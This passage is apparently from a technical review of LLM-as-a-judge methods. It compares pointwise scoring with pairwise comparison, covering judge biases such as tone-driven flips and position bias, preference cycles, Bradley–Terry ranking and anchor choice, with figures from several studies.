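The limits are too far apart to give a practical threshold. Comparison is certain to do better when $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2$ is smaller than $\sigma_c^2$. Since $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1/4, this requires scores to be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons. Scoring is certain to do better only if its noise is below about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Most real tasks fall between these limits. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise directly.

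Recording only which of two responses is better gives less information about the gap between them than recording the numerical difference, if the noise is the same in both cases. A standard statistical calculation shows how much less. If the responses are almost equal, 100 choices locate the gap as precisely as 64 numerical differences. If the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, 100 choices are only as precise as 13 numerical differences, because nearly all the choices favour the same response. So even for close responses, a comparison gives a better estimate of the gap than two separate scores only if its noise is at least about a fifth smaller than the noise in the difference between the scores.

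The researchers also tested the combined estimates on real answers. They repeatedly drew five workers from each version of three tasks and estimated the true values from those workers' answers. For spelling, the two protocols had almost the same squared error, 0.350 with scores and 0.358 with comparisons. For piano notes, the error was somewhat lower with comparisons (0.444) than with scores (0.508).

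Comparisons had a clearer advantage in ranking. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For spelling, it was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.513 with comparisons and 0.304 with scores. A team that only wants a ranking may therefore prefer comparisons, even if they give no better estimates of the values.

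The result for the third task, city distances, is weak evidence because the reported figures are inconsistent. It appears to show the largest advantage for comparisons, with a tau of 0.547 against 0.085 for scores. But if workers' scores put 20% of pairs in the wrong order, as the 2015 paper reports, their tau should be around 0.6. A tau of 0.085 fits the 46% error in the 2014 paper much better. The 2015 paper changed the error rate but kept the tau.

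### Conversations with chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested the protocols on open-ended text from the BlenderBot family of chatbots, which are now mainly of historical interest. Each test compared the main model, BlenderBot3B, with one of three others: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, or a model of the same size without the final training on dialogue.

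In one pairwise protocol, crowd workers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. In another, they read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. In the pointwise protocols, they chatted with one model, marked whether each reply had certain qualities, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers converted these ratings into win rates by sampling ratings of BlenderBot3B and another model and counting how often BlenderBot3B's was higher.

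They expected BlenderBot3B to be the better model in every pair and treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive protocol. The table gives its win rates when workers were asked which model they would prefer in a long conversation.

| BlenderBot3B against | Comparing each turn | Comparing whole conversations | Marking each turn | Rating the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same model without a minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
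| a much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| a model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Comparison has the clearest advantage in the first row, but the two models there differ only in reply length. The result shows that workers preferred longer replies more often when they saw both replies. It would be evidence that comparison tells better replies from worse ones more reliably only if the longer replies were better. A later section discusses differences that comparison makes too prominent.

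Pointwise ratings did better in the comparison with the smaller model. Ratings of whole conversations also did better than both forms of comparison at judging which model sounded more human or more interesting. The differences are small, though, and each of these win rates is based on only about 68 ratings per model, compared with an average of 324 judgements for comparing conversations.

The 93% in the last row partly reflects how the researchers counted. They gave each conversation to the model that won more of turns 2 to 6. Counting the turns separately gives 82%. Pointwise marking was also at a disadvantage because workers could only say whether a reply had a quality, the coarsest possible scale. When workers judged whole conversations, comparison and rating did about equally well, at 70% and 71%. The advantage of comparison seems to depend on choosing between replies during a conversation,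 when a nonsensical reply is hard to miss.

This study also provides direct evidence of the changing severity described in the previous section. Smith and colleagues found that pointwise ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online, so they had all four models rated at the same time. A team that rates one model in March and another in June doesn't have this safeguard, so pointwise rating would probably do worse in ordinary use than it did in this study.

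### How much do the two protocols have in common?

Bansal and colleagues found that people's scores and direct choices agreed on 40.6% of pairs. If the two had been unrelated, but with the same overall shares of ties and wins, they would have agreed on about 33%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early model by current standards, agreement was 42%, compared with 38% expected by chance.

The two protocols agree slightly more often when ties are left out. When both produced a winner, it was the same response in 66% of cases for people and 62% for the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

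The pairs behind these figures were hard to judge. All the responses to a prompt came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, so most were similar in quality. The pairs on which the protocols conflicted were closer in quality than the others, and the people comparing them disagreed more often. The protocols would presumably conflict less often on pairs with one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. The study also has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show which protocol was right.

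### The information in a model's other possible scores

A language model writes one score, but it first assigns a probability to every score it could write. Suppose a judge gives Response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives Response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The responses tie if we use the most likely score, which is 7 for both, but A wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if we average the scores weighted by their probabilities.

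In their 2025 study of these probabilities, Wang and colleagues tested how much the average helps. They used 2,985 labelled pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Scores ran from 1 to 9, and each comparison used both display orders.

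| Protocol | RewardBench accuracy | MT-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, most likely score | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Pointwise, average score | 88.0% | 83.2% |
| Pairwise, most likely answer | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| Pairwise, average over answers | 90.5% | 85.9% |

Using averages in both protocols reduces comparison's advantage over pointwise scoring from 5.7 to 2.5 points on RewardBench and from 5.1 to 2.7 on MT-Bench. About half of the advantage therefore came from discarding information that was already available from the pointwise judge.

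Ties explain nearly all of the 4-point improvement. On RewardBench, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The average score picked the right response on 72% of these pairs, 22 points above the 50% credit for ties, which adds $0.17 \times 22 = 3.7$ points overall. This is the rounding loss described in the previous section, and it also affects newer judges such as GPT-5.

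The usual treatment of an order swap similarly loses information. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The usual treatment counts these as two conflicting verdicts and declares a tie, but averaging them gives A a 65% chance, so A wins. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised the RewardBench accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 56.7% to 73.1% with a prompt that allowed ties.

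Asking a judge model to write out its reasoning before scoring can remove useful uncertainty from its scores. When GPT-4o did this, the spread of its possible scores on RewardBench fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because the scores then depended on a single line of argument. This had little effect on GPT-4o's accuracy, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's average scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

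### Weak judges are worse at comparing

Of the four judges in the study, only GPT-4o did best when it picked a winner directly. Wang and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the judge sees both responses and scores each one. The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for all three methods. It uses averages throughout and shows the better result from judging with or without written reasoning.

| Judge | Scores each response alone | Scores both side by side | Picks a winner |
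|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |

The three small models did best when they saw one response at a time. The researchers suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second response. Small judges also depended heavily on written reasoning when they had to pick a winner. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. Scoring both responses side by side avoided much of this loss. Mistral-7B reached 80.4% accuracy on MT-Bench this way, compared with 74.0% when it scored each response alone.

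A much larger test confirms how much the strength of the judge matters. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 open models with 15 evaluation protocols and tested them on 1,030 pairs of responses from four collections. With one short prompt, the weakest models were right about 50% of the time, which is chance level. Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest open model, reached 84.5%, and GPT-4o reached 85.7%. The study doesn't test scoring against comparing, because every protocol ends with a choice between two responses.

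The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On average, the 25 models were right on 66.2% of pairs with the short prompt and 59.4% with the prompt from AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o was right on 85.7% and 81.1%. Both prompts are pairwise, yet the difference between them is larger than the 2.5 points between scoring and comparing in GPT-4o's results on RewardBench. An experiment with only one prompt for each protocol therefore can't show that such a small gap comes from the protocol rather than the wording.

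PrePair, a protocol that combines the two ways of reading, had the best average result over the 25 models. The judge first analyses each response alone, then reads both analyses and picks a winner. But PrePair came only seventh when Liu and colleagues ranked each protocol by its result with the model that suited it best. Less capable models generally gained more from elaborate protocols, so a protocol's average over many models may not predict well how it will perform with a strong one.

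### What a different scale does to the scores

The choice of scale also affects pointwise judges' scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5-mini score its own responses on 13 scales, with the same prompt and criteria each time, and converting every score to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with a scale from 0 to 100, and 89.9 with an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48.

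Changing the scoring scale can change how responses rank, because their scores don't all move by the same amount. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, switching from a 0–5 to a 0–100 scale lowered the average score by only 0.7 points, but 24.2% of responses moved by more than 10 points. Some scores must therefore have risen while others fell. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale can move a score by at most 10 points, so it can't fully explain these changes.

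Scores change most when the scale has unfamiliar limits. When scores were converted to a 100-point scale, 16% of those given on a scale from 6 to 7 differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, which is just as wide, 81.5% did, possibly because the judge treats 7 as the natural top mark, which converts to only 80 out of 100 on that scale. Nobody would normally choose such a scale, but the result shows that a model's score doesn't directly reflect a fixed impression of quality.

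The scale mattered more for tasks that require judgement, such as assessing writing, than for tasks with a checkable answer. On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the judgement tasks, compared with 11.8% on the checkable ones. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale.

A finer scale can raise or lower a model judge's accuracy, depending on how the score is calculated from the judge's probabilities. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 99 possible scores instead of 9. When they used its most likely score, ties rose from 17% to 20% of pairs and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and rounded the result, ties fell from 16% to 3% and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%.

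Pairwise judgement avoids a numerical scale, but the choice of permitted answers still affects accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% when it had to pick a winner, 73.2% when it could also declare a tie, and 70.0% when it had five grades of preference.

### When each protocol won

Comparison did best when the judge was strong and the pointwise scores tied. But it doesn't always help with close pairs. People comparing the large and small BlenderBot models, which were hard to tell apart, did no better than people rating them separately. Comparison helps only if the judge can detect the difference when given both responses, and many small models can't do this reliably.

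The advantage of comparison over scoring also depends on the kind of task. In GPT-4o's results on RewardBench, with averages used in both protocols, comparison was well ahead on reasoning problems (93.6% against 88.0%) and also led on ordinary chat (98.3% against 94.3%). It was only slightly ahead on safety (90.8% against 89.7%) and slightly behind on the harder chat prompts (79.4% against 79.8%). The reasoning result fits the idea that a judge can use the conflict between two answers to locate a mistake. It is less clear why the advantage disappears on hard chat prompts, but judges of either kind can be misled by a response that looks good but fails to do what the user asked.

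Scoring did best with small judges. With a strong judge, it came close to comparison when the judge's average score, weighted by the probability of each score, replaced its most likely score. Developers who can't see a model's probabilities can't use this method, so for them a direct comparison by a capable judge is the simplest way to separate responses that would otherwise get the same score.

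## When does a side-by-side comparison mislead?

A judge that compares two responses looks for differences between them, and the difference it finds may have nothing to do with the question. Tripathi and colleagues use the term distracted evaluation for cases where a judge is given a criterion, such as formatting, but its verdict changes when a response changes in some other respect. Their distractors are the three tones from their test of equal pairs: assertiveness, prolixity (wordiness) and sycophancy (flattery). They instructed the model that rewrote the responses to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. The judges were again the four open-weight Llama and Qwen models. The researchers left out GPT models, partly because these strongly favour one position and don't provide the probabilities needed to correct for it.

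When these judges compared responses with equally good formatting, they rarely called a tie and tended to pick the response with the distractor. Assertiveness swayed the larger models most, while the smaller ones often chose the wordier version.

### How often a change of tone changes the winner

For open-ended questions, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of responses from MT-Bench. They recorded which response each judge preferred, rewrote the losing response to add a distractor, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. If the rewritten response now won, they counted a flip.

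| Judge | Flips when it compared the responses | Flips when it scored each one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of the preferences derived from scores. The choice of distractor made almost no difference, and larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

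A flip here isn't necessarily a mistake, because MT-Bench questions have no verified answer and a confident or courteous reply may be a little better than a flat one. Tripathi and colleagues say that they measured changes in the judge's behaviour, not its accuracy. The experiment also has no neutral rewrite for comparison. When a capable model rewrites a weak model's answer to change its tone, it may also tidy up the prose, which could cause some of the flips.

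### Could coarse scores explain the gap?

Scores may also flip less often because they are coarse. Suppose a judge's impressions of two responses are 5.6 and 5.4, which it reports as 6 and 5. An assertive rewrite lifts the weaker response to 5.9. A judge comparing the two would now prefer the rewrite, and the experimenters would count a flip. A judge scoring in whole numbers would give both responses a 6, and the experimenters don't count a tie as a flip.

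When a judge gives whole-number scores, the losing response is at least one point behind. If a change of tone raises the judge's impression of that response by a point or less, its rounded score rises by at most one, so it can tie but not win. A judge could therefore be swayed equally by tone in pairwise and pointwise judgements, yet reverse its preference far less often in pointwise ones.

Whether this happened depends on how the researchers calculated the scores. They describe both an average weighted by the judge's probabilities, which would be fine-grained, and a whole number from 1 to 7. Since more than 84% of the equal pairs got identical scores, either the researchers rounded the averages or the judges put almost all their probability on one score each time. Either way, the 9% is weak evidence of resistance to tone.

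A further experiment by Tripathi and colleagues provides better evidence. They reused the responses written to break one, two or three formatting instructions and made them assertive, but left the fully compliant ones unchanged. The judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were correct if they ranked the compliant response higher. Coarseness can't help here, because a tie doesn't count as correct.

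The assertive rewrite made the judges much less accurate when they compared responses side by side, especially when the real difference was small, with the worse response breaking only one or two instructions. Their accuracy barely changed when they scored each response separately.

But comparison helps little in judging formatting, since a judge can count paragraphs without seeing a second response. For completeness or depth, the benefit of comparison might outweigh the harm, but we can't tell from this experiment.

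Tripathi and colleagues also ask whether a developer could exploit the effect to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six models in the MT-Bench data under each protocol, then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under comparison, those three were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and they rose considerably. Under scoring, the bottom three moved less, but they included GPT-4, the strongest model in the set. The scoring ranking may therefore be hard to manipulate, but it was a poor ranking to begin with.

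### Differences that look larger side by side

Psychologists have found something similar in people. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people usually see several options when they choose, but experience only the one they chose. A difference that looks large in the comparison may matter little afterwards. Someone choosing between two televisions in a shop can see that one picture is slightly sharper, but at home they have no second screen to compare it with.

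The evidence for this is not entirely solid. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the work and records the outcome as mixed. In that study, *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues asked people to predict their happiness in imagined situations, such as selling 80 or 160 books. People who considered several sales figures together overestimated how much the difference would affect their happiness, relative to people who considered only one, but they didn't overestimate the effect of differences in kind.

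A side-by-side comparison can mislead by drawing a judge's attention to differences that users wouldn't notice, since most people who use a chatbot see one response at a time. A judge who compares a list of 11 side effects with a list of 14 will notice the three extra items, but a reader who gets only the shorter list may never notice that they are missing. The same attention to differences is useful when a judge needs to find a conflicting notice period in two contract summaries.

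Distinction bias leads people to exaggerate how much better one option is than another, such as selling 160 books rather than 80. If two responses differ in only one respect, this exaggeration won't change which one wins. It can change the winner when the judge has to weigh one difference against another, such as extra length against a factual error. If model judges behaved like the people in the replication, they would overrate differences in amount, such as length, but not differences in kind, such as whether a claim is true, so they would favour long responses with mistakes in them. This is only a hypothesis for model judges, because the experiments measured people's predictions of happiness.

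### Noticing a flaw and choosing the response anyway

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, looked at what model judges write when they get a comparison wrong. They used 1,131 human judgements of pairs of ordinary MT-Bench responses, and the 319 pairs in LLMBar-Adversarial, each of which has one response that follows the instruction and one that looks better but doesn't.

The researchers had the judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong choices on the misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it chose but gave the flaw too little weight.

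This figure needs some caution, because a judge that has to list weaknesses will usually list something, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, one prompt asks for a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. People preferred a headline that asks whether spinach is a brain food or just another leafy green. The judge chose a pun on "in it to win it" that states the finding directly, which is defensible.

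Jeong and colleagues propose PRePair, the protocol from the previous section, to keep the comparison from distorting the analysis. The judge analyses each response alone before comparing them. This requires an extra model call for each response, but an evaluator can reuse the analysis whenever the same response appears in another pair.

The table gives accuracy for the four judges that the researchers tested on both sets.

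| Judge | Ordinary pairs: scoring | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: PRePair | Misleading pairs: scoring | Misleading pairs: comparing | Misleading pairs: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

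Comparing was better on ordinary pairs, but scoring was better on misleading ones. Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. For the misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. For the ordinary pairs, they used the single score the judge wrote, which produces more ties and so put scoring at a disadvantage.

On the misleading pairs, the harm from side-by-side comparison shrank as the judges improved, from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o. Tripathi and colleagues found no such trend, but their four judges differed mainly in size.

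PRePair helped weak judges most. Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% over plain comparison across six judges on the misleading pairs. This figure averages relative gains, so a rise from 36.1% to 54.2% counts as a 50% improvement. In percentage points, the average gain is about 11. It may be only about 9, because the paper gives two figures for plain comparison by Llama-3.1-8B, 48.6% and 61.4%, and the 11-point average uses the lower one.

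For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, PRePair was still less accurate on misleading pairs than scoring each response alone. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 3 points each for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

In another version, the judge writes a separate analysis of each response but can see both. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs was only 37.6% in this version, so the improvement came from hiding the other response. With GPT-4o, the two versions had identical accuracy.

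### What an order swap repairs

An order swap removes position bias, a judge's preference for the first or second place, but leaves other biases alone. A simple model makes the difference clear. Let $q$ be the real advantage of Response A over Response B, $s$ the extra appeal of A's style, and $b$ the pull of the first position. The chance $P$ that the judge picks A is then given by

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q + s \pm b,$$

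with a plus sign when A comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. Averaging the two orders on this scale cancels $b$. But $q$ and $s$ always appear together, so no amount of swapping can separate them.

Suppose A is better than B and the two have the same style, with $q = 0.5$, $s = 0$ and $b = 0.8$. The judge picks A 79% of the time when A comes first and 43% of the time when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, so the usual rule gives a tie, although A is better.

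Now suppose A is worse but more assertive, with $q = -0.5$ and $s = 1$. The sum is again 0.5, so the judge still picks A 79% of the time in one order and 43% in the other. If the position bias is weaker, say $b = 0.3$, these figures become 69% and 55%. A then wins more often than not in both orders, whether it is better or only more assertive.

Tripathi and colleagues combined both display orders in their comparisons, but the judges still changed their preference in about 35% of cases when the tone changed.

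Adding more judges does not necessarily help either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe a pair from Chatbot Arena on which every model in a panel chose A and the human label was B. The panel's preference was extremely sensitive to the order of the responses, so swapping them would have exposed the problem. But judges with similar training data may also favour the same style, and then they can agree on the wrong answer in both orders.

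These biases vary in strength from judge to judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style bias, which concerns formatting such as headings and bullet points, and found that it ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across judges before any correction. The preference for long responses also differed between model families. A correction that works for one company's judge may therefore fail for another's.

### Preferences that run in a circle

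Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which would be impossible if they placed every response on one scale of quality. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce such a cycle on a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several responses each, and varied the display order. Llama-3-8B preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples, and Llama-3-70B did so in 7.6%. When the judges ranked three responses at once, replacing the third with another reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% to 17.0% of samples. A judge's preference between two responses can therefore depend on which third response is shown with them.

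Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges in more detail. For each prompt, the judge compared responses from three models in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities, counting an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent results on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every test.

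Most of these inconsistencies are patterns with ties rather than cycles. For example, A beats B but both tie with C. A judge who ranks the three consistently can still produce this pattern. If C lies halfway between A and B, the judge might prefer A to B 53% of the time, which counts as a win, and A to C only 51.5% of the time, which counts as a tie. Without the tie rule, the inconsistency rate falls to 0.3–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.3–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

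Position bias accounts for many of the inconsistencies that remain. Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4-Turbo's rate of inconsistency by 17% to 44% by showing it each pair in both orders instead of a single random order. They conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, because some inconsistencies occurred on prompts where swapping the order never changed the judge's favourite. For models of similar quality, however, this happened on only one of 217 such prompts, so the evidence there is weak.

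Written reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to position but also less consistent across pairs. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, it kept the same favourite after an order swap on about 71% of close pairs, compared with about 60% when it didn't. But the number of prompts on which its judgements were inconsistent across pairs rose from 68 to 153 out of 805, or from 23 to 47 if ties are left out of the count.

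An average rate can also hide a few very bad cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, one criterion at a time. For coherence, cycles made up only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. On the worst document, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 30.4% of triples, more than the 25% expected from random choices.

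One way to put such a figure in context is the coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use to test models that set priorities for emergency care and housing. If $T$ is the number of cycles and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible, the coefficient is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

Eight summaries form 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be cycles. The worst document had 17 cycles, so $\zeta = 1 - 17/20 = 0.15$. Coin flips would give 14 cycles on average, or $\zeta = 0.30$.

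A high coefficient doesn't mean the judge is right. Pokharel and colleagues warn that their checks "cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way". A judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle, provided no two responses had the same length. A consistent bias may be why GPT-3.5-Turbo had so few true cycles in the tests by Xu and colleagues, who suspect that other fixed biases determined its choices once the order swap had cancelled the position bias. A judge can also rank the responses differently on each run without producing a cycle in any of them. In the tests by Pokharel and colleagues, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings from run to run.

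Some cycles come from random errors on close pairs, and evaluators can reduce those by repeating the comparisons. Others may occur because the judge has no single order of preference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tries to tell the two apart by having models repeatedly choose the worse of two moral violations. The models' choices often didn't fit a judge that has a consistent order but sometimes departs from it. A later section explains how weighing several criteria can produce cycles even without random errors.

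Newer models are not always more consistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o had cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%, although GPT-4o is the oldest of the three. These rates aren't directly comparable with other cycle rates, because the study treats a triple as untestable when the first two comparisons rule out a cycle. If it leaves those triples out of the total, random choices would produce cycles 50% of the time rather than 25%.

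## How do comparisons become rankings, and what do they cost?

A comparison puts two responses in order. To rank more than two, an evaluator has to combine many comparisons, some of which will conflict. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each response $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

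Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. The scores can belong to single responses or to whole models that answer the same prompts.

### Fitting three responses

Suppose a panel compares three responses, A, B and C, 100 times for each pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 80 times. To fit the model, we find the scores that make these results most likely. If we set C's score to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.44 for B and 1.33 for A.

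| Pair | Observed win rate | Win rate under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 71% |
| B against C | 60% | 61% |
| A against C | 80% | 79% |

The fit misses each of the three win rates by about a point because it has only two gaps to adjust. The mismatch grows with the number of items. Fang and colleagues point out that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ separate win probabilities, but the model describes them with only $n-1$ free numbers. For 20 items, that is 190 probabilities and 19 numbers.

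This efficiency depends on every item having a place on one scale. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70 times out of 100, the fit would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every score leaves every gap the same. Evaluators fix it by setting one score to zero or by making the scores sum to zero. Many leaderboards also multiply the scores by about 174 to match the Elo scale from chess, on which A would lead C by about 230 points.

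### A ranking without a level

Because only the gaps matter, the scores can't show whether any of the responses are good. If one system beats another 90% of the time, the model puts them 2.2 points apart, but both may be excellent or both useless. Suppose one system invents two clauses in every contract it summarises and the other invents five. A careful judge will nearly always prefer the first, even though neither is fit for use. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, warn that such rankings cannot detect "collective incompetence".

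A win rate of 90% doesn't show how much better the winner is. If two systems gave identical responses except that one always left out a comma, a judge that noticed every missing comma would give the other a 100% win rate. A team that needs to know whether a system is good enough can score some of its responses individually, or include responses of known quality in the comparisons.

### What an anchor can resolve

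Comparing every pair of models takes many judgements, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each model with a single anchor and rank the models by their win rates against it. The choice of anchor affects how well the win rates separate the models. Suppose two models have scores of 0 and 0.5. Against an anchor at 0.25, they win 44% and 56% of the time. Against a much stronger anchor at 4, they win 1.8% and 2.9%. With 750 prompts, the first gap is nearly five times its standard error, while the second is less than one and a half times its standard error.

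*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how a ranking changes with the choice of anchor, the one model that all the others are compared with. Five judge models compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making about 866,000 comparisons. The study then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked the resulting ranking against the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set.

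The main reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to the anchor, the prompt separates them only if the judge records how badly each one lost. Even with slight and clear losses counted as different results, only 45% of the results separated two models when o3 was the anchor, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate it from another. An evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

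Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the extremes of 22 anchors tend to lie further apart than the extremes of five judges.

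The researchers recommend an anchor from the middle of the set, so a leaderboard needs a new one as models improve. A pilot with ten prompts and at least three models was enough to identify the worst anchors. With only three models, there is no reason to use an outside anchor, because comparing all three pairs takes the same number of calls.

Xu and colleagues found similar instability with 20 older models on AlpacaEval. They used each model in turn as the anchor, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then compared every pair and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. This raised the Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4%. When they corrected for response length, the same change raised it from 95.0% to 96.4%. The length correction added 11 to 14 points, so the judge's preference for long responses distorted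 the ranking much more than the single anchor did.

### Comparisons have to connect

If a team compares model A with B and C with D, but never compares across the two pairs, it can't rank all four. Adding the same amount to the scores of both C and D would fit the results equally well. Comparing every model with a shared anchor solves this problem because it links them all.

Comparisons must link all the items, but links alone don't guarantee finite scores. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If a response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large scores.

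Scores for responses to different prompts aren't comparable either, because no judge has compared a response to one prompt with a response to another. A response that scores 1.5 among poor answers to one prompt may be worse than one that scores −1 among good answers to another. Rankings of whole models avoid this problem because the same models answer every prompt.

### Counting the calls

The table shows how many times an evaluator has to call the judge for one prompt.

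| Responses | Scoring each one | Comparing with one of them as anchor | Comparing all pairs | Comparing all pairs in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| 22 | 22 | 21 | 231 | 462 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| $n$ | $n$ | $n-1$ | $n(n-1)/2$ | $n(n-1)$ |

A comparison call also costs more than a scoring call, because the judge has to read two responses.

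A Swiss-style schedule, named after a chess tournament format, reduces the number of comparisons. Each round pairs responses that have won about equally often and avoids rematches where it can. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to rank a software agent's attempts at the same programming task. With eight attempts, the judge makes 20 comparisons, in five rounds of four, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. For $n$ attempts, the number of rounds is $\log_2 n$, rounded up, plus 2, with a maximum of $n-1$.

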